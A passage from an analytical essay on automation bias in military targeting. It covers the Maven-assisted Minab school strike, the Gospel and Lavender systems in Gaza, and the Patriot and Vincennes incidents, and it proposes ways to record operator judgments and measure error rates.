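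The officials also described causes other than reliance on Maven. The administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the school. There is no comparison case to show whether planners using the same database without Maven would have noticed the mistake.

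As of mid-October 2026, no government appears to have published an official inquiry that attributes a wrong strike to reliance on AI. The Pentagon's investigation of the Iran school strike may become the first. Officials call its report nearly complete, but *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, says senior officials intend to withhold it until after the congressional elections at the earliest. United Nations investigators have published their own findings, which conclude that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. As the Los Angeles Times reports it, that conclusion concerns verification, regardless of which tools the planners used.

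### How long people reviewed targets

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said AI helped his personnel process information quickly while people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Both statements can be true, because a person can have full authority to reject a target but too little time to find a reason to. However, the "several minutes" covers only preparing the lists. Lawyers and commanders traditionally review targets after that, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing the school.

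Speed can also reduce the number of people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, an American unit of 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The smaller unit may see better-organized information, but it has fewer people to question details such as a football pitch in a military compound.

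In Gaza, the Israeli military used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters. According to early reporting, Lavender generated possible targets and operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect. Citing later reporting, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. They discuss the dispute only briefly, in a footnote, and do not settle it.

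The two accounts describe different faults. If operators approved names within seconds because they assumed the machine was right, they showed automation bias. Suppose instead that commanders had decided to approve every target to which a system gave an 80 percent chance of being a fighter. If those estimates were accurate, one target in five would be wrong even though nobody had overestimated the machine. The commanders would have chosen that error rate, and longer reviews would help only if operators had other evidence and permission to act on it. To tell which fault occurred, investigators would need records of when each recommendation arrived, what the operator looked at, and how often operators rejected recommendations.

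### What the cases add to the experiments

The incidents confirm that people make both main kinds of error outside the laboratory. Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification, and the Vincennes crew acted against accurate data. The cases also make it harder to conclude from the West Point study that military education protects officers from automation bias. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado were fully trained, and their training had taught them to trust the system. Tests of military training should therefore compare different kinds, such as fast drills and practice with false alarms.

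All the cases concern people who operate weapons or prepare targets. None shows a head of government following or rejecting a machine's advice on whether to go to war. But leaders affected how others used the machine at Minab, because the order for a rapid assault left less time for checking. An experiment could reproduce this by having senior officers set the deadline and then measuring how many of the machine's mistakes their staff catch.

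The records can't show how common such errors are, because armed forces investigate disasters but seldom document cases where relying on a machine went well. The Minab strike could have happened even if Maven reduced errors overall, for example if planners using it approved one wrong target in 1,000 and planners without it approved five. It is just as possible that Maven increased errors. Patriot has the most complete count, but two errors in 11 engagements are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. That count also leaves out false alarms that crews recognized in time.

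Investigators also know the outcome. A painted playground wall in a satellite image looks like an obvious warning after the strike, but analysts had many other sites to check beforehand. Armed forces could reduce both problems by recording what operators judged before they saw the machine's assessment, what they finally decided, and what the target turned out to be. After Minab, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind targets, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. Logging those anomalies, including the ones that staff had already noticed, would be a first step.
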